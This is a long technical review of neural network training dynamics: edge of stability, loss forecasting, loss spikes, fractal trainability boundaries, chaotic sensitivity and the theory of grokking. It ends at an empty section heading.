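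The longer test has its own weaknesses. The simulation keeps curvature fixed, but a real network's curvature can change a great deal over 300 million tokens, so a late divergence in the simulation is weak evidence about whether the real network was stable at the checkpoint. Meterez and colleagues also had to remove the most extreme 1% of sequences, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single large spike. Their grid is too coarse to distinguish a run exactly at the edge from one at 60% of it.

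The evidence that large-batch training runs at the edge of stability is strong, because two different methods agree. For small batches, the diagonal pattern is good evidence of a stability limit set by noise, and the short simulations don't contradict it. The threshold that Cai and colleagues found may mark the change from one kind of edge to the other. We are still uncertain how close small-batch runs come to their limit, and a test with a fine grid of learning rates, a fixed number of tokens and many random orderings would help to settle this.

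### How far ahead the loss can be predicted

If a quadratic approximation describes training well, the loss should be predictable from the gradient and curvature at a checkpoint. To test this, Meterez and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training. From each checkpoint, they trained on an approximate loss for another tenth of the token budget, then measured the true loss of the resulting weights.

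The linearized approximation treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its weights but keeps the usual loss formula. The quadratic approximation also replaces that formula with a quadratic. The table gives the share of the full token budget for which each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. That share can be at most 10%.

| Starting checkpoint | Batch 1, linearized | Batch 1, quadratic | Batch 64, linearized | Batch 64, quadratic | Batch 1,024, linearized | Batch 1,024, quadratic |
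|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Early in training, the approximations failed almost immediately, but near the end they worked for most or all of the window. The early failure means the gradient and curvature at a checkpoint don't contain enough information to predict even the loss for long.

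The late success seems largely due to the falling learning rate, which dropped to a tenth of its peak in these runs and moved them away from the edge. With a constant learning rate, the approximations tracked the loss very poorly, and Meterez and colleagues suspect that the edge of stability is responsible. This is some evidence that being near the edge makes the loss harder to predict from a local approximation. But a lower learning rate also means smaller steps, which keep the weights where the approximation is accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

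Forecasting with this method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training on the approximate loss with the actual batches. Comparing models of different sizes can be more practical. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, compares four models with 3.7 billion to 36 billion parameters, all trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When each model's loss was divided by its final value, the curves nearly coincided throughout training. The division guarantees a match only at the end, so the earlier agreement shows that the shape of a small model's loss curve was a good guide to that of a larger one.

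A good forecast of the loss can still miss a new ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. An ability that lowers the loss by 1 on one token in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.001. If the average falls by 0.05 over the forecast window, a forecast of that fall accurate to within 10% can be off by 0.005, five times the new ability's contribution.

The linearized network also can't change how its outputs depend on its weights, so it leaves out much of how a network builds new internal circuits. The approximation fails early, which is consistent with such circuits forming then, but Meterez and colleagues measured loss, not abilities.

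Kalra and colleagues link curvature to abilities more directly. They continued training OLMo-2 7B on mixtures of mathematical text and ordinary web text, having first measured how large a step on each mixture could be without raising the loss on the original web data. Scores on mathematical word problems improved most when the steps exceeded this limit, while scores on a broad knowledge test held up best when the steps stayed within it. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the 70% that the curvature measurements suggested. Curvature can thus help predict a trade-off between abilities a model already has, which is different from predicting when a new one will appear.

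### Curvature and loss spikes in large models

In large pre-training runs, the loss sometimes jumps, and engineers often respond by restarting from an earlier checkpoint. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) found a way to track the largest curvature at every step of such a run. The direction of largest curvature usually turns only slightly between steps, so they start each search for it from the previous answer, and about five rounds are enough.

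One study compared models with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which had 8, 16 and 32 layers respectively. The smallest trained smoothly. In the two larger models, the preconditioned curvature surged during warm-up and crossed the stability limit, and the runs diverged. The learning rate was deliberately high, at 20 times the value used for a standard, well-tuned run. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) likewise connects early instability to learning rates too large for the sharpness, especially after a short warm-up.

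To test whether curvature was causing the instability, Ramasinghe and colleagues kept half of the layers inactive during warm-up, then switched them on gradually. This limited the curvature and prevented divergence on all three text datasets, whereas ordinary training diverged on two of them. The result is evidence that high curvature causes divergence, although deactivating layers changes other things too. The surges in curvature coincided with the spikes, so the experiments don't show how much warning the surges would give.

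Spikes in the largest models are harder to explain. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In a 900-million-parameter model trained with a falling learning rate, 91% of spikes began in the first 40% of training, compared with 43–67% in the runs that kept the learning rate at its peak. This fits the idea that a falling learning rate moves a run away from the edge of stability, but only one run had a falling rate, and its model was also the smallest.

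Gradient size gave little warning of spikes. In the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, it predicted a spike only within the last ten steps before it, and the rise in gradient size may have been part of the spike itself. Gradient size 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable information.

Yet some spikes were largely determined further in advance. Near step 199,555 of that model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. An automatic monitor repeatedly restarted training from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. When the engineers went back to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. Something in the later checkpoint therefore made a spike likely at least 38 steps in advance, even though such spikes generally couldn't be predicted that early from the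 size of the gradient. Curvature may be the cause, but the replays alone can't establish that.

Rounding errors can also cause loss spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied runs that collapsed only after long training. The scores in the model's final layer had grown so large that rounding errors became serious. Those errors grew rapidly before the collapse, and runs at lower numerical precision collapsed sooner. A monitor that tracked only curvature could miss this kind of failure.

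*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists three possible mechanisms for loss spikes in large runs and treats which one causes them as an open problem. The curvature may rise past the stability limit during training, noise may carry the weights from one valley into another, or the weights may start in a region that is too steep and bounce out of it, which researchers call a catapult. In a two-weight example of a catapult, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then recovers as the weights settle in a flatter part of the valley. A spike can therefore change the network even if the loss returns to its old value.

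## Small changes of learning rate at the boundary of divergence

The loss usually comes back down after a spike. But at a high enough learning rate the run diverges, meaning that the weights and the loss grow without limit. The boundary between settings that train and settings that diverge fits the definition of a critical point, because the long-run behaviour changes in kind there. In small networks, the boundary isn't a single value or even a smooth line.

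### Zooming in on the boundary

In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network on 272 random examples with random labels. The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden tanh units, one output and 272 weights, and each of its two layers had its own learning rate. To make one map, Sohl-Dickstein ran 500 steps of full-batch gradient descent at every point on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of the two rates, about 17 million runs in total, using the same data and starting weights each time.

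The next map covered a region half as wide, placed on the boundary. Sohl-Dickstein repeated this about 50 times, until the computer's number format could no longer distinguish neighbouring learning rates. New detail kept appearing across more than ten powers of ten in scale, as in a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale.

The same thing happened with a different nonlinear function, with no nonlinear function, with batches of 16 examples, with a single training example, and when the average starting weight was varied instead of one of the learning rates. However, Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions by hand and notes that some stretches of the boundary cannot be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the output layer trains, and the problem becomes linear regression, which has a simple stability limit.

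### What a fractal boundary does to a forecast

The fractal dimension measures how intricate such a boundary is. Suppose we cover the map with small squares and count those the boundary crosses. If we halve the sides of the squares, a smooth curve crosses twice as many, while a boundary of dimension D crosses 2^D times as many. A boundary that crossed every square would have dimension 2. Sohl-Dickstein's estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

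If someone knows both learning rates only to within ε, they can't be sure whether a run will diverge when the boundary passes within ε of those rates. The share of settings this close to the boundary is proportional to ε^(2−D).

| Dimension D | Uncertain share left after a tenfold gain in precision | Gain in precision needed to halve the uncertain share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth curve) | 10% | 2 times |
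| 1.17 | 15% | 2.3 times |
| 1.55 | 35% | 4.7 times |
| 1.98 | 95% | about 10¹⁵ times |

At the top of the range, knowing the settings more precisely makes the outcome almost no easier to predict. At the bottom, prediction is hardly more difficult than with a smooth boundary, so a fractal boundary does not necessarily prevent prediction. The table applies only to a region that the boundary runs through. Well away from the boundary, a rough value of the learning rate is enough to predict the outcome.

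### From a small transformer to a single weight

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) made similar maps for a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most language models. The model had two layers and 95,973 parameters, and learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. One axis of each map was the learning rate of the attention layers, and the other was the rate for everything else. In one part of the boundary, the boundary's fractal dimension stayed between 1.96 and 1.98 as the grid spacing shrank from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹¹. In two other parts, it was about 1.82 and 1.56.

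For these figures, Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its loss ended below 40% of its starting value and had settled down. The remaining runs included some that hadn't strictly diverged but had learned less, such as a model that still produced a few English words. A map of independent coin flips would also have a dimension close to 2. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the outcome is erratic in this region, but weaker evidence that the boundary has a self-similar shape.

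A fractal boundary requires neither a network nor data. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on a single weight x with the loss

x² + a cos(2πx/ℓ),

which is a parabola with ripples of height a and wavelength ℓ. On the bare parabola, runs diverge above a learning rate of 1. With a = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, Liu tested up to 2³² intervals between 0 and 1.5 and found boundary points at every scale, with a dimension of 0.996. The maximum on a line is 1.

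The ripples make the slope change quickly with x. Two runs with slightly different learning rates reach slightly different values of x, where the slopes may be very different, and the runs then move apart. The fractal appeared once a/ℓ² exceeded about 0.05, the point at which the loss begins to curve downwards in places. The losses of real networks also do this, so the same mechanism could operate in them, although Liu tested only artificial losses. In the rippled parabola, the fractal region lies entirely above the ordinary limit of 1, because the parabola dominates far from the minimum and the ripples cannot cause divergence at lower learning rates.

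Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved exact results for a slightly richer problem, in which two weights u and v have to multiply to a target y. The loss is ½(uv − y)². From almost every starting point, gradient descent converges if the learning rate is below the smaller of 1/|y| and

8 / (s + √(s² − 16y(uv − y))), where s = u² + v²,

and fails if it is above. For y = 1 and a start at u = 3 and v = 1, the limit is 0.438.

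This boundary is smooth, so it is easy to predict whether a run converges, but it is hard to predict which solution the run reaches. Near the limit, a tiny change in the starting weights can lead to a solution with any sharpness up to 2/η. When Liang and Montúfar added a penalty on large weights, a common way to keep training well behaved, the boundary became fractal, with a dimension of about 1.25. But they also derived a learning rate below which the penalized problem converges from almost every start, and showed that below half that rate it always reaches the nearest solution, so both convergence and the final solution are predictable in this model.

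### Chaos in runs that still learn

A run can also be chaotic without diverging. Two copies of a network with almost identical weights may separate exponentially while the loss of both keeps falling. Here the Lyapunov exponent is the rate of separation per training step, not per layer.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured how fast nearly identical training runs separate. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a network with 64 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then compared it with copies whose starting weights were each shifted by at most 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 10, the exponent for the growth of the distance between them averaged about 0.68 over 50 starting points, so the distance nearly doubled at each step. It levelled off after about 30 steps. *Dynamical stability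 and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* had earlier used the same method on a network with 83 parameters and found hints of both regular and chaotic training.

The exponent was not positive at low learning rates and became positive somewhere between 1 and 10. At a rate of about 7.5, nearly every starting point led to exponential separation, and the network needed the fewest steps to reach 90% test accuracy. At extremely high rates, the network learned nothing useful. Jiménez-González and colleagues suggest that chaos speeds up learning by making gradient descent search more widely. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights further at each step, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

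This chaos differs from training at the edge of stability, where the oscillation corrects itself. Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images, using the same starting weights and many learning rates η. Over a range of moderately large rates, the final sharpness was close to 2/η and varied smoothly with the rate. At higher rates, small changes in the rate made the final sharpness jump unpredictably, and it took almost every value below 2/η.

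### Changing one weight

These experiments used unusually high, constant learning rates. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied an ordinary training recipe in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a residual network during training on CIFAR-10, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, with no other source of randomness. After training, they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier means the networks have settled in separate valleys of the loss.

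Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through, and after the halfway point a change had to be about a tenth the size of the initial weights to matter. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which a change of size 10⁻⁷ produced a large barrier only if it was made early. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network reduced the sensitivity but did not remove it.

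Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, but the early change seems to have altered more than the order. When Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other, the barrier remained. The copies' internal responses to images also differed. A better matching method might still have lowered the barrier.

The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially over training, unlike in the digit experiment. Kwok and colleagues used a warm-up and then a declining learning rate, which may explain the difference. Ordinary training is therefore "chaotic" only in the loose sense that the final weights depend strongly on tiny early differences.

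Fine-tuning starts from a trained network and is usually less sensitive, but more pre-training does not always reduce sensitivity. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model BERT on a question-answering task, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. They found a similar trend for OLMo on mathematical word problems.

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) proposes a stronger kind of unpredictability. With an ordinary fractal boundary, almost every starting point lies in a small region where every point leads to the same outcome, so we can predict the outcome if we know the starting point precisely enough. In a riddled basin, every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different one, so no finite precision can make that outcome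 certain.

Ly and Gong showed that a network with four weights meets the conditions for riddling at a learning rate of 2.7. To halve the chance that two nearby starting points led to different outcomes, they had to bring the points almost 10,000 times closer together. In a 12-layer image classifier, reducing the distance between starting points by ten orders of magnitude made no measurable difference to that chance. In 48% of cases, flipping the last binary digit of a weight changed which neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to zero by the end of training.

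The evidence for riddling in the larger network is indirect. Ordinary chaos could produce the same flat result, because exponential growth erases the effect of the initial distance. At a growth rate of 0.1 per step, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1 in under 400 steps. The distinction between riddling and ordinary chaos hardly matters for forecasting, since no one can specify weights beyond the last digit a computer stores.

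### How close useful learning rates come

Sohl-Dickstein remarks that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability. Some evidence from language models supports this. In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), momentum improved training mainly by allowing a higher learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, a model with momentum reached a low loss, while one without it diverged. An engineer seeking the lowest loss therefore has a reason to move towards the boundary.

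The margin between a good learning rate and an unstable one varies a great deal. In *A Refresh Interval Does Not Fully Specify a Refresh Schedule*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 350 million parameters on six kinds of text. On a collection of books, the runs became unstable at only twice the best rate tested. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used a rate of 0.0003 for a 24-layer model, but a 40-layer model of the same size had loss spikes at that rate in some configurations, so the researchers cut it to 0.0001. Cai and colleagues found that language models still trained at peak rates well above the best range, though to a higher loss.

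Even a twofold margin is far larger than the spacing between learning rates in the maps, which goes down to 10⁻¹¹ and below. The width of the erratic region matters more, but nobody has mapped that region for a large model. Engineers look for a workable rate by experiment. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a project that continues the training of existing language models, used short pilot runs at each model size and chose the intermediate rate that gave the lowest stable loss.

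Away from the boundary, the effect of the settings is much simpler. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 networks with random settings in each of three cases: a small language model, the fine-tuning of a larger one, and an image classifier. Near the best settings, the results fitted a smooth quadratic surface plus random noise that followed a bell curve. This region covered 44%, 57% and 34% of the sampled settings in the three cases. A sample of that size can't reveal fine detail, and an erratic dependence on the learning rate might look like noise, but the noise was small. When Lourie and colleagues retrained the image classifier 128 times at each of eight settings, the standard deviation of its error rate was only about 0.12 percentage points at all but the two worst settings.

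Language models trained with different random seeds can have similarly close final losses. Wang and colleagues estimate the variation at about 0.002. A forecaster can therefore predict a run's loss quite well without being able to predict any of its weights.

Networks with similar scores can still give different answers. In Ly and Gong's image classifier, pairs of networks with almost identical starting weights disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, and making the starting weights even closer did not lower that figure. Smaller learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, but performance also got worse in most of the configurations they tested.

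## Delayed generalization in small models

A network can fit all its training examples but keep failing on new ones for thousands of steps before it starts to get them right. This delayed generalization is called grokking. The loss on the training examples is already low during the delay, so the training curve gives little sign of the later improvement.

Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in *Grokking* (2022), using networks trained on small tables of calculations. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 59-hour clock, 40 + 30 is 11, and there are 3,481 possible sums. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest, where memorizing the training sums doesn't help. Power and colleagues found that accuracy on new sums could rise from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted its training set, and that smaller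 training sets needed more training to get there. The amount of data is therefore a natural candidate for a control parameter.

### A threshold in the data

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) derives a critical point for grokking in logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single unit. The model has to separate two clusters of points that differ along one axis and have random noise in d other directions. The right solution relies on the informative axis, but with few examples the model can also fit the training set by using coincidences in the noise.

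If the clusters are very thin along the informative axis, the problem simplifies. Reflecting one cluster through the origin gives all N examples the same label, and the model's output becomes

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x holds an example's d noise values, w holds the weights on them, and b is the contribution of the informative axis. The loss is the average of ln(1 + e^f), so training pushes every output downwards. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the accuracy on new examples is

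Φ(−b/(σ‖w‖)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z and ‖w‖ is the length of w. When −b is twice σ‖w‖, for example, accuracy is 97.7%. To generalize perfectly, −b has to outgrow σ‖w‖ without limit.

Whether test accuracy approaches 100% depends on the training set. If all N examples lie on the same side of the origin along some direction in the noise, the model can keep lowering the loss by increasing w along that direction. Both w and −b then grow without limit in a fixed ratio, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If no such direction exists, w settles at a finite length while −b keeps growing as the logarithm of training time, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

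Wendel's theorem gives the probability that such a direction exists. It equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is one half when d/N = 1/2. With 100 examples and 40 noise directions, the probability is about 2%. With 1,000 examples and 400 noise directions, it is below one in a billion. The change at d/N = 1/2 therefore sharpens as the system grows, as it should at a true transition. This threshold is the same as the perceptron's limit of two random examples per weight.

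This critical point comes from the data and the task. The model has only one layer, so it has no growth factor χ to set to 1. The theory also assumes an infinitesimally small learning rate η, so training cannot reach the stability limit 2/η. An engineer could move the model away from this critical point by collecting more examples, but not by changing the initial weights or the learning rate.

### Why the delay grows near the threshold

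Just below the threshold, no direction puts every example on one side, but some directions put almost all of them there. Increasing w along one of these directions lowers the loss on those examples and raises it only slightly on the few others. The loss is therefore nearly flat in that direction, and its minimum is far away.

Beck and colleagues capture this with just two training points, at −1 and at g, where g = 1 − 2d/N measures the distance from the threshold. If w now stands for a single noise weight multiplied by σ, the loss is approximately

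½(e^(b − w) + e^(b + gw)).

The first term falls as w grows, and the second rises very slowly if g is small. They balance at w = ln(1/g)/(1 + g), which grows without limit as g approaches zero.

The table follows from these formulas, assuming that b starts at 0 and that the noise is so strong that w settles almost at once. Times are in units of 1/η.

| d/N | Final noise weight w | Curvature along w at b = 0 | Time to fit both training points | Time to 95% test accuracy |
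|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 3.8 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.499 | 6.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 53,000 |

As the model nears the threshold, the curvature falls roughly in proportion to the remaining distance, which is the usual cause of critical slowing down. The model fits the training points sooner when it is closer to the threshold, but it takes far longer to generalize because −b grows only logarithmically and must outgrow a larger w.

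The delay grows without limit only if d/N approaches 1/2 and the noise also becomes very strong. With weaker noise, w grows slowly enough for −b to keep up, even at d/N = 1/2. In experiments with 40,000 examples and σ = 5, Beck and colleagues saw marked grokking only when d/N approached 1/2 from below. With Adam, they also saw it at σ = 1.

The ratio d/N stays fixed during training, so the model never crosses the critical point, but being close to it slows generalization. This explains the delay better than it explains a sudden jump. In the two-point example with d/N = 0.49, test accuracy passes 60% at time 3, 80% at time 44 and 95% at time 1,000. The improvement is late but gradual, and it is predictable, at least for someone who knows the noise and the distance from the threshold.

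Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in other settings also happens near a critical point. Their earlier work on linear regression supports this, since the delay there grew near a different threshold, d/N = 1. But they have no proof for networks with hidden layers or for modular addition. Even in their own model, generalization is perfect only when the clusters are thin. With thicker clusters, generalization still came late near the threshold, but final accuracy was below 100%.

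### Looking for the threshold in modular addition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether modular addition has a similar threshold. Their control parameter was the fraction of all sums that were in the training set. They used p, the number of hours on the clock, as the system size and kept the transformer the same. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal responses to held-out sums were in a few directions. It was the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the top five directions to the variance in all the others.

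For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random weights and computed

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets denote averages over the 50 networks. At a true transition, the curves of U for different system sizes should cross at the same value of the control parameter. With 13 primes from 53 to 251, they crossed near a training fraction of 0.39. A finer sweep with primes up to 397 put the crossing near 0.42 and reduced the spread between pairs of sizes from 0.057 to 0.019.

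Bi and colleagues also compared the variation between networks at different sizes. In a crossover, the peak in this variation should level off as p grows, but a power law fitted the peaks much better than a curve that levels off. This is some of the best evidence that grokking involves a real transition, because it tests the effect of size directly. However, the finer sweep covers only six sizes, and the comparison rules out only one simple form of crossover.

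The type of transition is still unclear. For the two largest primes, U dipped below zero, which can indicate a first-order transition. A first-order transition should also produce two distinct groups of networks near the threshold, but the distribution of the order parameter had a single peak.

These measurements describe networks at the end of training, which lasted at most 40,000 steps. Smaller training sets need more steps, so some networks below the threshold might have generalized with more training. The boundary could therefore depend partly on the step limit, and repeating the sweep with a higher limit would show whether it moves.

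### First-order accounts

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, had already derived a first-order transition for two kinds of task. In one, a network with one hidden layer learns a function with a large linear part and a smaller cubic part, both of which depend on a single direction in the input. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's incoming weights and that direction.

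Researchers added noise to training and ran it until the weights reached a statistical equilibrium. At high noise, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. As the noise falls past a critical level, a second kind of neuron appears, with an overlap near +1 or −1. The two kinds then coexist over a range of noise levels, like vapour and droplets in a slowly shrinking container. In experiments with 200 networks at each scale, the cubic part began to appear at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the change became sharper as the networks and training sets grew together.

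A single neuron's overlap jumps, but the share of neurons that have jumped grows gradually, so the network's error does not have to jump. In the theory for modular addition, the mixed state, in which only some neurons have jumped, extends from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% over that range.

The control parameters in this theory are the noise, the amount of data and the width of the network. They don't include training time, so the theory can't be used to predict when a given run will generalize. Its main approximation also removes the gap between training and test performance, although Rubin and colleagues found the same specialized neurons in networks with limited data, where the gap does appear.

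Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, add the missing timescale. They propose that a network can get stuck in a valley where it has learned only some of the features in the data, until the noise from random batches carries it over a ridge. By analogy with chemical reactions, the average wait should be

τ = τ₀ exp(cB/η),

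where B is the batch size, η the learning rate, and τ₀ and c are constants for the valley.

The researchers tested this in a linear network with three layers, 170 weights and two features to learn. Penalizing large weights creates the extra valleys. A network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. When the researchers started a network in the valley with one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly. In another run, with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed high for about 1,500 passes before it dropped sharply towards the training error. Across a tenfold range of learning rates η, the logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in 1/η, consistent with the formula.

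These experiments show that a trapped network can produce a curve like grokking, but not that networks which grok are trapped, since the randomly started network had no delay. The ridge height that Ersoy and Wiesner inferred from the waiting times was about fifty times that of the lowest ridge in their calculated landscape. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space, which is plausible but leaves the size of the barrier poorly explained. They also cite *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, which looked in grokking networks for the barrier that a first-order transition would imply, found none, and proposed that grokking is a slow relaxation like that of cooling glass.

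### Avalanches in the gradient

Ping Wang looked for critical behaviour in the gradients during training. The avalanches here differ from those in the forward signal of untrained networks. Wang takes the gradient at one step, with one number for each of the network's N weights, and places these numbers on a random graph. The largest 10% count as active, and each passes 30% of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold too. The size of the avalanche is the total number of active events over at most 20 rounds. Comparing networks of different sizes then gives an exponent D, defined by

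largest avalanche ∝ N^D.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) applied this to networks learning XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned XOR to 1.20 afterwards. But XOR has only four possible inputs and the networks trained on all of them, so the experiment involved no delayed generalization. The altered gradients also fed back into training.

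The follow-up, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), addressed both problems. Wang trained transformers on 80% of the sums for p = 59, and D fell from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 afterwards. D also fell below 1 for p = 47, but stayed above 1 in networks that failed to generalize. In control runs, Wang computed the avalanches from copies of the gradients so that the measurement couldn't affect training. The exponent differed from the original runs by up to 0.14. Wang considers this difference small, but it is larger than the gap between 1 and either 1.12 or 0.92.

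The measure itself pushes D towards 1, because a fixed 10% of the components are active at the start, which makes the first round always proportional to N. Across the range of transformer sizes, an exponent of 1.12 means that avalanches were about 40% larger relative to N in the largest network than in the smallest, while an exponent of 0.92 means that they were about 20% smaller. Some property of the gradients changes modestly around the time of grokking.

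Wang interprets D = 1 as a critical state that attracts the network, partly because the two tasks cross it in opposite directions. However, independent random gradients also give D = 1, and both tasks end up on the other side of this value, whereas an attracting state should hold them at it. The crossing also disappears when Wang plots D against ordinary training time instead of aligning the runs by the moment each one generalized, which no one knows in advance. D separated successful from unsuccessful runs 100–200 epochs early, but the unsuccessful group included networks of other widths, so part of that difference may come from size.

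### A sudden drop without crossing a critical point

A long plateau and a sudden change can also occur when no setting crosses a critical value. The simplest example is a quantity x that changes at the rate

ẋ = r + x².

If r is negative, x has two resting points, where it stops changing, and the lower one is stable. The two points merge when r reaches zero, and this merger is called a fold bifurcation. If r is slightly positive, x has no resting point, but it moves very slowly near zero, where its speed is r. Physicists call this slow region a ghost of the vanished resting point.

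The variable x takes π/√r time units to pass from far below zero to far above it. This is 31 units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001, of which x spends 294 within 0.1 of zero. An observer would see a standstill followed by a jump, although r is constant and the system does not cross the nearby bifurcation.

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, found such ghosts in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Here x describes the network's activity during one attempt at a task, while training changes r. The task is to keep the output off for a time T and then turn it on. Starting from x = 0, the activity escapes after π/(2√r), half the full passage time. The loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong,

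|T − π/(2√r)|,

as long as the output turns on before the attempt ends at 2T.

When r is much too large, changing it hardly affects the loss, so the gradient is small and learning is slow. As r falls, the gradient grows as 1/r^(3/2) and learning speeds up. If T is 100, r starts at ten times its best value and the learning rate is 10⁻¹⁰, then training takes about 1,540 steps according to the formula. The loss falls only from 68 to 64 in the first half. It is still 50 after 90% of the steps and 25 after 99%, and then it drops to zero. Dinc and colleagues saw the drop at about step 1,500 in their simulation. Since r stays positive throughout, the drop involves no bifurcation.

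They then trained a recurrent network of 100 units, restricting its weights so that a single variable described its activity. The loss again fell abruptly as a ghost formed, and the number of resting points never changed. At a higher learning rate, the network crossed a bifurcation, which ended learning. Its output never turned on, and the gradient was practically zero.

Some sudden improvements did involve a bifurcation. In a harder task, the network had to remember which of two cues it had received and respond after a delay. The loss dropped sharply twice. At the first drop, a bifurcation gave the activity two stable states, one for each cue. At the second, ghosts formed and delayed the response. The two drops looked alike on the loss curve, so one could not tell from the curve alone which drop involved a bifurcation.

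### Waiting near a saddle

Training can also stall near a saddle. If all the weights are very small, the output is close to zero, and so is the gradient, because the gradient for one layer depends on the product of the other layers' weights. Training stays slow until the weights have grown.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long this takes when r layers start at a small size ε and the others start at ordinary size. A simplified version treats the size of each small layer as one number a, which grows at the rate

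da/dt = Γa^(r − 1),

where Γ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. With two small layers, growth is exponential and the wait is ln(1/ε)/Γ. With more, growth is even slower at the start, and the wait becomes a power of 1/ε. The table gives the time for a to grow from ε to 1, in units of 1/Γ.

| Initial size ε | Two small layers | Three small layers | Four small layers |
|---|---|---|---|
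| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the same scaling holds for a broad class of smooth nonlinear networks, and that it depends on the number of small layers rather than the total depth. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks (2021)* had found a related difference in linear networks, where the saddle has directions of negative curvature if there are two layers but zero curvature in every direction if there are more. A plateau can therefore have near-zero curvature even when no setting is near a critical value.

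The wait is predictable from the initial weights and the data, but the theory does not apply directly to modular addition because it requires the inputs to have some linear correlation with the target. Over the full table of sums, knowing one of the two numbers gives no information about the answer, so Γ is zero. Saddle escape and the recurrent-network model explain plateaus in the training loss, but in grokking the network has already fitted the training set. An explanation of grokking has to account for the lag in performance on new examples.

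Weight decay offers one such explanation. If a memorizing solution needs larger weights than a general one, the delay could be the time weight decay takes to shrink them. With the settings of Bi and colleagues, weight decay alone would halve the weights in about 1,400 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the delay under this kind of penalty. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) treats the overall size of the weights as the control parameter and measures its causal effect on the delay. Such a delay could be long even if the weights shrink steadily and predictably.

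### Measurements that could separate the accounts

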